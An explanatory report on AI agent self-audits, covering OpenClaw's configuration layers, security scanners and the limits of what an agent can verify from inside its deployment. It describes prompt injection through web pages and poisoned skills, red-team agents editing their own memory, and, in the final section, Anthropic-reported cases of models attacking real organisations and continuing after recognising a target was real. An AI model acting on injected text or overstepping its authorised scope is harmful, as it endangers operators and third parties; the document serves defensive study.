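# Can AI Agents Secure Their Own Configurations? The Self-Audit Problem in Agent Security

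## What an agent's configuration contains and what a self-audit must establish

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it use tools and act over several steps. If a disk is full, a chatbot can explain how to free space, while an agent on the same machine can list the files, delete the old ones and report what it did. The software around the model, called the harness, runs the model's tool calls and applies permissions and approvals. The agent's configuration consists of the settings that determine what the agent can reach, who can instruct it and which of its actions need approval.

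Since an agent can read files and run commands, its operator can ask it to check its own settings. A self-audit is a security check that an agent carries out on its own deployment. If the agent then changes settings to remove access or add protection, it is hardening the deployment. Whether anyone should rely on the result depends on what the configuration contains and exactly what the operator wants to know.

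The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other national cyber agencies, describes an agentic system as a language model plus external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. The agencies advise organisations never to give such a system broad or unrestricted access, because its privileges determine how much harm it can do. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry *configuration settings* covers any parameter in hardware, software or firmware that affects a system's security or functions. That definition predates agents but still fits them, although part of an agent's configuration is ordinary prose, which the model interprets afresh each time it reads it.

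### The layers of a configuration

OpenClaw is a useful example because its developers document its settings in detail. It is an open-source assistant that people run on their own machines and reach through chat services such as WhatsApp or Slack. A central process, the gateway, receives messages and connects them to the model and its tools. OpenClaw's *Security* recommends deciding first who can talk to the agent, then where it can act, and considering the model last, on the assumption that somebody will manage to manipulate it.

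The outermost layer is therefore the set of people who may instruct the agent. By default, an unknown person who sends OpenClaw a direct message gets a pairing code, and the agent ignores that person until the operator approves the code. The operator can instead restrict direct messages to a fixed list of senders or open them to anyone. Group chats have their own lists. The operator's own programs manage the gateway through a network address called the control port, and anyone who authenticates there counts as an operator. If several people can message one agent, they share all of its authority over tools. Text from people who have no right to instruct the agent can also reach the model, because OpenClaw by default passes along quoted messages and thread history from senders outside the approved list.

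The next layer is the tools, which include file access, a browser, outgoing messages, scheduled jobs and often a shell that can run any command. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports that the company's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, treats arbitrary code execution as the gravest risk in any agent that an attacker can reach. Removing the shell does not fully remove this risk, because an agent that can write files can add a line to a start-up script, and another program will later execute that line.

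Approval settings determine which tool calls need a person's permission to run. OpenClaw's default for a single trusted operator lets commands run on the host machine without approval, which its developers describe as intentional.

A sandbox is a restricted environment, such as a Docker container, that separates the agent's commands from the rest of the machine. In OpenClaw it is optional, and while it is off, commands run on the host unless the operator has explicitly required the sandbox. Separate settings control whether sandboxed tools can read or write the agent's working folder, and an "elevated" mode runs commands outside the sandbox. An operator can easily get one of these right and another wrong, so a declared setting (the value in the configuration file) must be distinguished from an effective setting (the behaviour that the running system enforces).

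Inbound network settings control who can connect to the agent, and outbound settings control where the agent can connect. NVIDIA recommends blocking all outbound connections except those on a short list. Where operators had done this, the red team had to work through the agent's own conversation, which made its attacks slower and less reliable. The team could still often get credentials out, because the agent typed them into the chat.

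An auditor has to know where credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that give access to other services) are stored, who can read them, what they permit and when they expire. The red team found tokens in code repositories, command histories and environment variables, and an agent with a shell can print its environment variables with a single command. But the service that issued a token holds the information about what it permits.

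An agent's instructions and memory are the prose part of its configuration and consist of the standing prompt, instruction files and notes from earlier sessions. NVIDIA's testers got agents to edit their own memory and instruction files, and used those edits to plant the idea that the tester was an authorised user. MITRE (2026), an American non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, found that OpenClaw stored text from web pages, users' commands and output from third-party add-ons in the same way, without trust labels or expiry dates.

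Those add-ons, the last layer, include plugins, "skills" (packages of instructions and scripts) and servers that offer tools over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to models. OpenClaw's plugins run inside the gateway process, so installing one means trusting its author with whatever the gateway can do.

### A home server with six faults

The following example is invented, as an illustration. A family runs an assistant on a home server and talks to it by chat. It manages backups, files and a calendar, and it has a shell tool. Its deployment has six faults:

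- **A.** The control port is open to the local network without a password.
- **B.** Every user account on the server can read a file that holds a key.
- **C.** A group chat is open to strangers while the shell tool is on.
- **D.** Someone filled in the sandbox options and never switched the sandbox on.
- **E.** The token for the cloud backup service has administrator rights, which only the cloud provider's console shows.
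- **F.** An installed extension contains hidden instructions to the model.

These faults are all plausible. OpenClaw's documentation warns against faults much like A to D. A later version of OpenClaw's *Security* notes that the project's container images accept connections from other machines by default, so an operator can have half of fault A without changing any settings.

The six faults have to be found in different ways. The port and the key file can each be found in one place on the server. Fault C exists only as a combination, because strangers in a group chat are a serious danger to an agent with a shell but only a nuisance to one that can just talk. D looks safe to anyone who reads only the sandbox options. E may not be visible from anything on the server, and finding F requires reading the extension's text and understanding what it would make a model do.

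### Misconfigurations, software vulnerabilities and prompt injection

A misconfiguration is a setting that gives more access or less protection than the operator intends or the task needs. NIST's *misconfiguration* defines the term as an incorrect or suboptimal configuration that may lead to vulnerabilities. It adds that NIST generally counts configuration issues as vulnerabilities, although one of its validation programmes reserves "vulnerability" for software flaws. *The Common Misuse Scoring System (CMSS)* divides vulnerabilities into software flaws, security configuration issues and misuse of software features. For agents, it is better to reserve "vulnerability" for software flaws, because misconfigurations and software flaws have different remedies.

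Four cases that MITRE investigated in early 2026, all involving OpenClaw, show the difference.

In January a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control interfaces exposed on the public internet. The researcher could read credentials from the configuration files and use the chat interface to gain full control of the container. This is the same misconfiguration as fault A on a larger scale, and closing the port fixes it.

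On 1 February a researcher reported the software vulnerability now numbered CVE-2026-25253. If a user clicked a crafted link, the attacker's page could connect to the local gateway, rewrite the agent's configuration, turn off user confirmation and run commands on the host. Because the flaw is a coding error, the remedy is a corrected version of the program.

A case of prompt injection followed two days later. In prompt injection, an agent treats text it reads as an instruction. Researchers at the security company HiddenLayer built a web page whose hidden text made the model call an execution tool, which added lasting instructions to the agent's future prompts. No patch or setting removes this weakness entirely. OpenClaw's developers write that guardrails in the system prompt do not solve it, and they close reports of prompt injection without action unless the attack also gets past a policy,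 a login or a sandbox. However, the configuration determines how much an injected instruction can do.

The remaining case, a poisoned skill that researchers planted in a public registry as a demonstration, corresponds to fault F. It combines a prompt injection, hidden in the skill's text, with a configuration decision to install the skill with full privileges.

An auditor will find it harder to apply the words "than the operator intends" than to draw the boundary with other faults. An agent that answers anyone without a login may be a mistake, or it may be a public information service working as planned. The settings alone cannot show which it is, and Microsoft tells administrators to confirm with an agent's owner that a setting is unintentional before changing it. An auditor who does not know what the deployment is for will therefore raise false alarms and miss real faults.

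### How common the faults are

Over six months, NVIDIA's red team assessed agents ranging from simple coding tools to assistants that run all day. The same four failures recurred among the agents that proved exploitable: no control over who could use the agent, tools that allowed arbitrary code execution, no limits on outbound connections, and secrets in plain text. Missing access control was the most common. Several agents held an individual employee's credentials but answered any authorised user of the internal network. NVIDIA does not report how many agents it assessed or how often each failure occurred.

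Microsoft's security researchers published a list of ten misconfigurations that they see repeatedly in Copilot Studio, the company's product for building agents with little or no programming. The ten are agents shared with a whole organisation; agents that require no login; risky direct web requests; email actions that could carry data out; dormant agents and connections; agents that act with their maker's credentials; keys written into the agent's logic; unreviewed MCP tools; agents with no instructions; and agents whose owner has left. The list gives no rates either, but it adds an account of how these faults arise in ordinary work. A maker switches off the login for a test, or pastes in a key while debugging, and the test version goes live. Microsoft describes a help-desk agent that a support worker connects to an internal database and leaves without authentication, assuming that only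 colleagues will use it. By Microsoft's count, this simple agent has more than half of the ten faults.

Arrakis Security, a vendor, examined thousands of agents in its customers' production systems over 12 weeks. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* reports the results. Of the agents examined, 82% had at least one exposure, and 46% of those had two or more, or about 38% of all agents. The vendor found that 22.9% had an unsecured trigger, such as a web address that starts the agent for anyone who knows it. Another 19% relied on keys or tokens that never expire and are stored in the configuration. About 76% of enabled agents had not run for 60 days but still had their access.

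The 82% figure deserves some suspicion, partly because it comes from a security vendor's own customers, who may not resemble other companies. Arrakis also found that 70% of agents connected to a service it classes as sensitive, and that 99.4% of those had no verified system for inspecting outbound data. Outbound data inspection is one of its exposure categories, so if every such gap counts, about 70% of agents qualify on that ground alone, whether or not their operators intended to have such a system. The narrower figures for triggers and embedded keys are better measures of misconfiguration in the sense used here, and a rate of roughly one agent in five is still serious.

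Hidden instructions in extensions are harder to count. Straiker (2026), also a security vendor, judged roughly 5% of the skills in one marketplace to be malicious or high risk, a broader category than fault F.

These findings show that deployed agents, their settings and their add-ons contain plenty of problems for an auditor to find. Much of the measured evidence on how well language models find such problems comes instead from reviews of program code.

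### Diagnosing, repairing and vouching

An operator who asks an agent to "check your own security" may be asking for any of three jobs.

Diagnosing means finding the faults and describing them correctly. To do this, the agent needs access to the relevant facts, enough skill to recognise a fault, and some knowledge of what the operator wants. The home assistant may diagnose fault B correctly but have no way to learn about fault E.

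Repairing means changing the settings without breaking the service. An agent that correctly identifies a problem can still do damage by fixing it. Closing the control port may lock the family out, and revoking the cloud token stops the backups. Repair also requires permission to change settings, which is itself a risk. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that operators prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges, so an agent whose operator follows this advice can repair less by itself.

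Vouching means giving someone else good reason to believe the result. A family member may accept the assistant's word, but an employer or a customer whose data passes through the agent has grounds to ask for more. In fault F, for example, the hidden instructions could tell the model to report that all is well. The reader could not distinguish that report from an honest agent's report on a sound system. The strongest answer is attestation, which is proof of a system's state from a component that the system cannot alter. It belongs with the other controls that operators place outside an agent's reach.

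An agent that succeeds at one job may still fail at the next. For example, it could find and fix every fault on the server and still not be qualified to certify the result.

### Four possible auditors

The simplest auditor is the agent itself, reading its settings and judging whether they are secure. But it may have chosen some of those settings, so its judgement could be affected by self-attribution bias, a model's tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct when the conversation presents it as the model's own.

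The agent can also run a scanner, a program that compares settings with a fixed list of rules and doesn't rely on a model's judgement. OpenClaw includes one, which the operator or the agent can start with a single command. In this arrangement, the agent runs the scanner, interprets its output and decides what to do about it. Strictly speaking, only these two arrangements are self-audits.

A second agent can do the review instead. It can be the same model in a new conversation that does not contain the original work (a fresh-session review) or a different model (a cross-model review). Either review helps less if the two agents have correlated misses, meaning that they overlook the same faults more often than they would by chance.

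The last candidate is a human. On the home server, a family member can log in to the cloud provider's console, see the administrator rights of fault E, and say whether anyone meant the group chat to be open. It is less certain that they would notice a sandbox that is fully configured but switched off.

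## What a configuration scanner finds and what it misses

A scanner can report only the conditions its developers specified in advance, such as a port that accepts connections from other machines without a password. OpenClaw's built-in scanner, `openclaw security audit`, is a good example because its developers publish the list of conditions it checks.

### From a rule to a finding

A plain run reads the configuration file, the permissions on OpenClaw's files and folders, the rules for each chat channel and the plugin installation records. According to OpenClaw's *Security CLI*, the run changes nothing and does not load the plugins, so an operator can easily repeat it after every settings change.

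OpenClaw's *Security audit checks* lists about 120 checks. For one of them, `gateway.bind_no_auth`, the program looks up the address on which the gateway listens and whether a password or token protects it. If other machines can connect without either, the program reports a "critical" finding and names the settings to change. Less serious conditions get "warn", and "info" marks facts that are useful to know but may not need action. Sometimes the severity depends on other settings. For example, an unprotected web interface on the gateway is normally a warning, but it becomes critical if other machines can reach it.

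The scanner doesn't use a model, so the same version gives the same findings on the same settings, regardless of who chose them or how the operator phrased the request. An agent that reads the configuration file without the scanner may give different findings on the same settings.

With the `--deep` option, the program also scans the code of plugins and skills for dangerous patterns, runs any checks that the plugins supply, and tries to connect to the running gateway. According to *security audit command reference*, an unofficial guide to the source code from April 2026, the program waits up to five seconds for the gateway, tests its login, and adds a warning if the connection fails. If both the connection and the login succeed, the auditor knows that a gateway is running and accepts the auditor's credentials, but not whether it would reject someone without valid credentials or whether the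 running system enforces its other declared settings.

The code scan covers at most 500 source files per plugin or skill and skips files larger than one mebibyte. If it stops early, it reports the scan as truncated, and an agent summarising the results should not present that scan as clean.

### Why the automatic repair changes so little

Before the audit runs, the `--fix` option restricts OpenClaw's sensitive files to the owner's account and switches chat groups that are open to everyone to an approved list. It does not replace passwords or keys, disable tools, change who can reach the gateway over the network, or remove plugins. Only 15 of the roughly 120 checks in the catalogue have an automatic repair, and all 15 concern file permissions.

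OpenClaw's *Running the security audit* describes the option as intentionally narrow but gives no reason. The likely reason is that the right permission for a key file rarely depends on what the deployment is for, whereas the right network address depends on which machines need to connect. Replacing a token also requires updating the programs that use it. OpenClaw has a separate command that replaces a webhook token (which outside programs use to send events to the agent) if it is also the gateway's password, but the operator must then give those programs the new token, or they will stop working.

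Even the change to group chats can lock out legitimate members. On WhatsApp, the repair adds already approved senders to the new list if it has a record of them. In other channels, somebody may have to add members before they regain access.

The set of repairs also changes between versions. In July 2026, OpenClaw still listed a repair that made the program hide sensitive details in its logs, but the current documentation omits it. An agent that relies on its memory of the older version could report a repair that never happened.

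Some third-party tools go much further. ClawPinch, another scanner for OpenClaw, has a documented workflow in which the agent works through every finding in order of severity, runs the suggested fix or devises its own, and scans again. The second scan only checks whether the rules still match, so it can't detect whether a fix has stopped the backups from running.

### The home server under the audit

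The documented checks apply to the six faults on the family's server as follows.

| Fault | Documented check | Severity | Does `--fix` repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A.** Control port open without a password | `gateway.bind_no_auth` | critical | No |
| **B.** Key file that every account can read | `fs.config.perms_world_readable`, if the key is in the configuration file | critical | Yes |
| **C.** Group chat open to strangers, with a shell | `security.exposure.open_channels_with_exec` | critical if the shell is unrestricted, otherwise warn | Partly: it restricts the group |
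| **D.** Sandbox options filled in, sandbox off | `sandbox.docker_config_mode_off` | warn | No |
| **E.** Cloud token with administrator rights | None | – | No |
| **F.** Hidden instructions in an extension | None for the instructions themselves | – | No |

The audit should catch the open port, the open group chat and, with one simple rule, the inactive sandbox.

Whether the audit catches fault B depends on where the key is. If the key is in OpenClaw's store of model credentials, the audit reports it, but only as a warning. If the family keeps it in a backup script in some other folder, no documented check covers it.

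The audit may miss loose file permissions even in OpenClaw's own folders. it-huset's *Security Audit Example* (2026) covers a real installation with several agents, running a version from February 2026. The plain audit returned no critical findings and one warning. The operators still drew up nine recommendations, the first about WhatsApp login files that every account had permission to read. OpenClaw's main folder may have kept other accounts out anyway, since the audit did not flag it, but the operators chose to restrict access to the files.

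A scanner could in principle ask the cloud provider about fault E, but OpenClaw's catalogue contains no such check.

The deep scan looks for dangerous patterns in code, so it would miss fault F, a hidden instruction written in ordinary prose. According to the *security audit command reference*, the audit also does not search the agent's instruction and memory files for injected text. The audit can warn that plugins are present without an approved list, but it would give the same warning for harmless plugins.

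The same guide counts 37 documented security issues in OpenClaw and estimates that the audit catches about six of them. Most of the rest are coding errors. The count is unofficial and some months old, but the low catch rate is consistent with a tool that inspects settings rather than code.

### When a warning is not a fault

A scanner compares settings with its developers' expectations, which may differ from the operator's intentions. For example, OpenClaw's audit flags unrestricted shell access for the agent, even though that is OpenClaw's default. OpenClaw calls this finding "not proof of a bug" and advises operators to restrict shell access only if their situation requires approvals or a list of permitted commands.

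Acting on the one warning in the it-huset example could have made the installation less secure. The warning was that the gateway had no list of trusted reverse proxies, which are programs that pass visitors' requests to a server along with the visitors' original addresses. This installation had no proxy, and its gateway accepted connections only from the same machine. If the operators had silenced the warning by adding the machine's own address to the list, any local program could have sent the gateway a forged visitor address, including an agent under the influence of a prompt injection. it-huset therefore recommends leaving the setting empty. The current catalogue describes this check as one for proxy headers that are present but untrusted, so a newer version of the scanner may not raise the warning on such a machine.

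The deep scan of the same installation also produced a critical finding. The rule behind it flags code that reads environment variables, which often hold secrets, and also makes network calls. Many programs that steal data match this rule, but so does a legitimate plugin that reads its own key and sends it to the service that issued it. After checking which part of the plugin the gateway loads, it-huset judged the finding a false alarm. The loaded part got its key from the configuration, and only a separate command-line tool read the environment.

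Operators can record such conclusions. OpenClaw lets them suppress a particular finding and attach a reason, and the output then carries a permanent note that somebody has filtered it. A reason such as "trusted local plugin" supplies the missing information about intent, at least if the person who wrote it was right. (Who may approve a suppression matters a great deal when the agent can edit the file.)

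### Settings that are dangerous only together

An open group chat and a shell may each be acceptable alone but not together, as in fault C, so OpenClaw's audit includes checks that compare who can reach the agent with what the agent can do. One check covers open chats combined with a shell. Others cover open chats combined with "elevated" mode or with tools that can manage plugins and scheduled jobs.

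Another check catches failed attempts to restrict an agent. An operator who wants a read-only agent might disable the tools for writing and editing files but leave the shell on. Each setting works as described, yet the agent can still change files through the shell unless a sandbox prevents it.

These checks are probably the most valuable part of the audit, since someone reading the settings one at a time will tend to miss such faults. But someone has to think of each combination beforehand. About 120 conditions already form more than 7,000 pairs, and OpenClaw's developers have written rules for only a few.

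A combination can also include something the scanner has no information about. On the home server, the open group chat and the cloud token together may let a stranger delete the family's backups. The audit reports the chat but can't connect it to the backups.

### Scanning the agent's code

OpenClaw's audit works for only one product. *AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes a scanner for agents that developers build in Python. The scanner reads both program code and configuration files, but most of the evidence about it concerns code, and its evaluation did not include live deployments.

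In code, Agent Audit traces whether text from a user or a model can reach a dangerous operation, such as a function that executes whatever it receives. Each finding gets a confidence value, which starts at 0.90 in a function that the agent can call as a tool and at 0.55 in an ordinary function. A finding needs 0.60 to count as a warning, and the scanner suppresses anything below 0.30. If the code appears to clean its input first, the scanner multiplies the value by 0.20, so a finding in a tool function drops from 0.90 to 0.18 and is suppressed. The scanner counts a check of the input's type as cleaning, although a malicious command can pass a check that the input is text.

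The scanner checks configuration files for MCP servers that have overly broad file access, require no login or come from an unverified source. It also checks for hidden instructions in tool descriptions, which are similar to fault F.

Zhang and colleagues tested the scanner on 22 samples containing 42 faults that experts had marked. It found 40 of them, a recall of 95%, and raised six false alarms. They also tested two general-purpose code scanners for comparison. Semgrep found 10 faults and Bandit found 11, both without false alarms. Bandit's published recall of 29.7% excludes five of the faults, and its recall across all 42 is about 26%.

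This comparison gives the scanner an advantage. Ten of the 42 faults were in MCP configurations, which Semgrep and Bandit do not interpret. The same researchers wrote the rules and assembled the test, so the 95% shows that the scanner finds the kinds of fault its designers had in mind, but it is weak evidence of the rate on unfamiliar agents.

All six false alarms came from rules about MCP configurations, where the scanner also found all ten real faults. So about six of its 16 configuration findings were wrong, and none of the other 30 were. The numbers are small, but the pattern makes sense, because a developer may have intended to give broad access to a folder, whereas a function that executes untrusted text is nearly always a mistake.

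### What a score of 83 means

*ClawKeeper* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of protections for OpenClaw, including a scanner, a repair module and a separate agent that watches the working one. The scanner checks for exposed ports, weak file permissions, missing logins and credentials in plain text. It also scores the deployment out of 100, and the published example scored 83.

Liu and colleagues publish no formula for the score, so a reader can't tell whether the missing 17 points stand for one open port or a dozen trivial warnings, or whether a server with 83 is safer than one with 75. A score of 83 doesn't mean that an attack has an 83% chance of failing. A scanner also can't deduct points for a fault it has no rule for. If its rules had the same gaps as OpenClaw's, the home server could reach 100 with the administrator token and the malicious extension still in place.

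The example report also gives a high severity rating to the gateway's address setting, "loopback", which normally means that only programs on the same machine can connect. ClawKeeper recommends the explicit address 127.0.0.1 because different environments may interpret the word differently. In its own example, it-huset lists the "loopback" setting, combined with a login token, as already correct. Both positions are defensible, but the same server could lose points under one set of rules and not the other.

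Liu and colleagues measured how well the whole system handles misconfigurations. It succeeded in 17 of 20 test cases, which included a gateway open to every network without a login. The best competing tool succeeded in 13. They designed the test themselves, and it measured the combined protections, so there is no separate figure for the scanner.

### Risks that remain under any settings

*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenClaw and five products based on it with 205 hostile requests. The requests covered 13 kinds of attack, from gathering information about a machine to destroying its files. OpenClaw carried out 40 of the 205 requests when it used GPT-5.4 mini as its model.

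The 40 requests that OpenClaw carried out included 26 of the 43 for information about the machine and its network, and 14 of the 162 in all other categories. The information requests involve commands that list network connections, running services or the contents of folders. Attackers use these commands to plan their next step, but administrators also use them every day, and the home assistant needs them when the family asks why last night's backup failed.

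An operator can block these commands by removing the shell, but that also makes the assistant much less useful. While the shell is available, no setting can distinguish the family's question from an intruder's, because both lead to the same command. Settings can limit who may ask and where the output can be sent. If someone with permission to ask has bad intentions, or the request was planted in a web page, the model has to detect the danger.

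Models differ in how well they resist attacks. When Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-5.4 mini with Kimi-K2.5 in OpenClaw, the number of successful attacks rose from 40 to 50. GPT-5.4 mini refused all 14 attempts to obtain credentials, while Kimi-K2.5 carried out four, including a search for passwords in the command history. However, Kimi-K2.5 complied with slightly fewer requests to explore the machine. OpenClaw's audit checks the choice of model only crudely, by warning about models of up to 300 billion parameters that have web tools and no sandbox.

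Wang and colleagues did not vary the security settings, so we can't tell from their figures how many of the 40 attacks a tighter configuration would have stopped. It would surely have stopped some, since in certain tests the agent read files outside its working folder, which a properly restricted sandbox should prevent. Some of the attacks counted as successful also did little. One example, for another product called AutoClaw, is a series of commands that print test words on the screen. The claim that some risk remains under every setting therefore rests mainly on the argument that ordinary commands can be used for both legitimate work and attacks, which seems strong even without a measurement.

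### What the agent must add to the scanner's output

The scanner gives an agent a long list of checks that it doesn't have to remember, including several combinations that are easy to miss. Self-attribution bias can't affect the findings, because they don't depend on who chose the settings, but it may still affect how the agent interprets them. Because each finding has a fixed identifier, a person can look it up or compare this week's results with last week's. Zhang et al. and Liu et al. compared their scanners only with other security tools, never with a model reading the same settings unaided, so their results don't show how large a scanner's advantage over such a model is. But for checks as mechanical as file permissions, an agent has little reason to prefer its own reading.

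The agent then has to decide which problem to fix first, and severity alone is a poor guide. OpenClaw advises starting with anything that is open to outsiders and has tools enabled, then dealing with network exposure, and only later with file permissions and plugins. On the home server, the group chat therefore comes first. The inactive sandbox should be fixed along with it, even though it is only a warning, because it lets a stranger's command reach the host.

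The agent also needs facts from the family, because the audit reports the same open port whether or not someone manages the gateway from a laptop in the living room. If someone does, the remedy is a password. If nobody does, the gateway should accept connections only from the server itself.

After the repairs, the scanner may report no critical findings, and the agent could pass this on as good news. Although the scan result would be accurate, it would give a misleading picture of the server, where the cloud token still has administrator rights and the extension still contains its hidden instructions. An honest report would say that the audit checked neither.

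## What an agent can learn about its deployment from the inside

OpenClaw's scanner reads declared settings and, in its deep mode, makes one test connection to the gateway. An agent can do more because it can try things out with its tools. But it works from inside the deployment, and some facts that determine whether the deployment is safe exist only on machines it cannot inspect.

### How declared and effective settings come apart

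A declared setting can differ from the one in effect without any bug. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an optional sandbox that limits which files and internet domains a shell command can reach. On Linux the sandbox needs two extra packages. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that if either is missing, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox. The settings file still has the sandbox switched on, so an agent that reads only the file will report protection that doesn't exist. A separate option prevents Claude Code from starting if a package is missing.

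Settings can also come from several files. Claude Code combines the user's settings, the project's and any that the organisation manages centrally. For on/off options the organisation's value takes precedence, but lists include the entries from every file. A developer can therefore add to the list of commands that run outside the sandbox, and the organisation has no option to prevent it. The meaning of an entry may also depend on which file it is in. In a list of readable folders, a single full stop refers to the project folder in the project's settings, but to Claude Code's own settings folder in the user's settings.

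Claude Code has a panel that shows its combined settings and another view that shows missing packages. An auditor should prefer these to the raw files, but the combined settings show only what the program is meant to enforce. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) recommends recording changes at the point where they take effect and comparing the record with an independent observation of the configuration.

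If an operator wants an agent to have "no internet access", that restriction has to become an entry in a file, then a value inside a program, and finally a rule that the operating system applies. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) lists keeping restrictions intact across such interfaces as one of four aspects of access control that need rethinking. Two published flaws show how a restriction can get lost between these stages.

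### Two correct files that the software did not enforce

The first flaw, CVE-2025-66479, was in sandbox-runtime, Anthropic's library for isolating commands. The library failed to enforce the network restriction when the list of allowed internet domains was empty. According to the official advisory, carried by CIRCL (2025), Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, a bug in the sandboxing logic caused the failure, and version 0.0.16 fixes it.

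The other flaw affected Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. When the agent ran in a mode that approves tool calls automatically, it ignored the operator's detailed list of permitted tools, according to Miggo, a security company that reproduces the text of advisory GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g (24 April 2026). Google has since changed this behaviour.

An audit that only reads the settings file would pass both systems. Comparing the file with the vendor's advice would also have missed the problem in Gemini CLI. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* reports that Elad Meged of Novee Security, which builds agents for security testing, demonstrated the problem using the configuration Google's documentation recommended for untrusted input.

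The severity scores are not much help to an auditor. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the Anthropic flaw 1.8 out of 10, while OSV's *Gemini CLI* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, gives the Google advisory the maximum score. The two scores use different versions of the scoring system, and the Google advisory also covers a second flaw, in how the program decides which folders to trust. An operator who left the domain list empty to cut off network access would hardly have considered the Anthropic flaw minor.

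An agent could have caught either flaw with a harmless test, such as requesting an ordinary web page or running a trivial command that was not on the list, but only under the right conditions. The Anthropic advisory describes a failure only where the policy allowed no domains, so a test with one allowed domain would probably have missed it. The agent can also compare its software version with published advisories. This is easier than testing, but it works only after someone has found and published the flaw.

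### What the agent can read, try and never see

The table applies this distinction to the layers of a typical deployment, with the provider's policies as an extra layer.

| Layer | Can read | Can test by trying | Cannot see from inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Lists of approved senders | Very little, since it cannot easily pose as a stranger | Who knows the password or has an approved person's phone |
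| Tools and approvals | Tool descriptions and approval rules | Whether a harmless call runs | What other programs later do with its output |
| Sandbox | Sandbox options | Whether it can create a file outside its folder | Whether routes it did not try are closed |
| Network | Listening addresses, lists of allowed domains | Whether it can reach a given address | Upstream firewalls, and how the machine looks from the internet |
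| Credentials | Where a key is and which accounts can read it | Whether one particular request succeeds | The key's full rights, and who else has a copy |
| Instructions, memory and add-ons | The text and code on the machine | How an add-on behaves on a sample task | What a remote service does with the data it receives |
| Provider's policies | Published documentation | Whether the provider refuses a request | Filters, monitoring and data retention on the provider's servers |

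Testing a restriction by attempting a forbidden action works best for the sandbox. If the operating system refuses to let the agent create an empty file outside its working folder, the agent learns that the write is actually blocked, which it could not learn from the settings file. Claude Code's sandbox applies only to shell commands and the programs they start, while permission rules govern the agent's other tools, including its file editor, so a refusal in the shell does not show that the editor would be blocked too. A successful write is also ambiguous, because Claude may retry a blocked command outside the sandbox if the user approves, and the test file may then appear even though the sandbox is working as designed.

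Network tests are harder to interpret. A successful connection shows that a path to that address exists, but a failed one may be due to the sandbox, a firewall on the router or a server that is down, and the agent may get the same error message in all three cases. Inbound access is even harder to assess. The family's assistant can see that its control port accepts connections from the local network (fault A), but it can't tell whether the router also forwards that port from the internet. To find out, someone has to check the router or try to connect from outside.

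Fault E, the cloud backup token with administrator rights, shows the limits of both reading and trying. The agent can find the token, see which accounts on the server can read it and confirm that last night's backup succeeded. None of this reveals whether the token has administrator rights, because a token that could only upload backups would work equally well. Some cloud services let the agent look up the token's rights. Otherwise, it would have to try something only an administrator can do, such as listing the account's other users. Success would show that the token has too much access, but failure would rule out only one excess permission among perhaps hundreds. Trying to delete a backup would be the most informative test, but if it worked, the family would lose that backup.

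Even a harmless test may go beyond what the family authorised. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents stay within their instructions, distinguishes permission from technical ability. An agent may be able to delete the files in its workspace without having permission, and the benchmark deliberately leaves such actions unblocked to see what the agent does. The same distinction applies to an audit, because the family gave the assistant a token to make backups, which is different from exploring the cloud account. It is safer for the agent to report that it doesn't know the token's rights and ask someone to open the provider's console.

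The agent also can't see what happens to its output. Meged's work on coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI found that failures tended to occur between stages of the workflow. For example, the harness approves a command because it only reads data, and a later stage publishes the result, although each decision looks reasonable alone. An agent that checks its own permissions would find a read-only command and no reason to object, since the publishing step may belong to another program with its own settings. Meged recommends tracing every path by which a later stage with different privileges uses the agent's output, which requires a view of the whole workflow.

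### Agents that were told they had no internet access

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. Nobody had asked the models to audit their configuration, but the case is useful because they had false information about their own network, and Anthropic could read the reasoning they wrote as they encountered contrary evidence.

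Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes models doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve hidden text. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the machines could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the environment. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Each of the three models involved drew a different conclusion from what it saw.

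Claude Opus 4.7 accounted for four of the six runs. Its fictional target shared its name with a real company's website, and when the model had trouble reaching the simulated target, it found the real company online and attacked it. In all four runs, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it did not stop. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

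Claude Mythos 5 mistook the real internet for a simulation and published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package ran on 15 real systems. To open a PyPI account, the model had to find an email provider that would accept it, and it also tried to obtain money for a phone number. Anthropic thinks a human participant would probably have realised by then that this was not a simulation. The model had considered that possibility early in the run, and noted that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet was real. It then decided that it was in a simulation because it did not recognise the authorities that had issued the security certificates for its connections, although they were genuine, and because the system's clock showed 2026. When automated scanners began to install the package, the model took them for scripted actors.

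An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later found that the machine belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

All three models had evidence from the test an auditor would recommend: they had tried to connect to the internet and succeeded. But the prompt let them explain anything they found as part of the simulation. Anthropic describes this belief as arguably reasonable, because such exercises often include realistic details. That defence is fair for the early part of each run, but weaker for the four runs in which Opus 4.7 recognised that a system was real and carried on.

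A self-audit can easily go wrong in the same way. If an operator states in the system prompt that an agent runs in an isolated container, the agent may explain away a successful outside connection as a permitted exception. It would do better to treat the statement as another declared setting and report the contradiction. Mythos 5's reasoning about the date suggests a related problem. A date, certificate or software version may look wrong to a model merely because it is newer than the model's training data.

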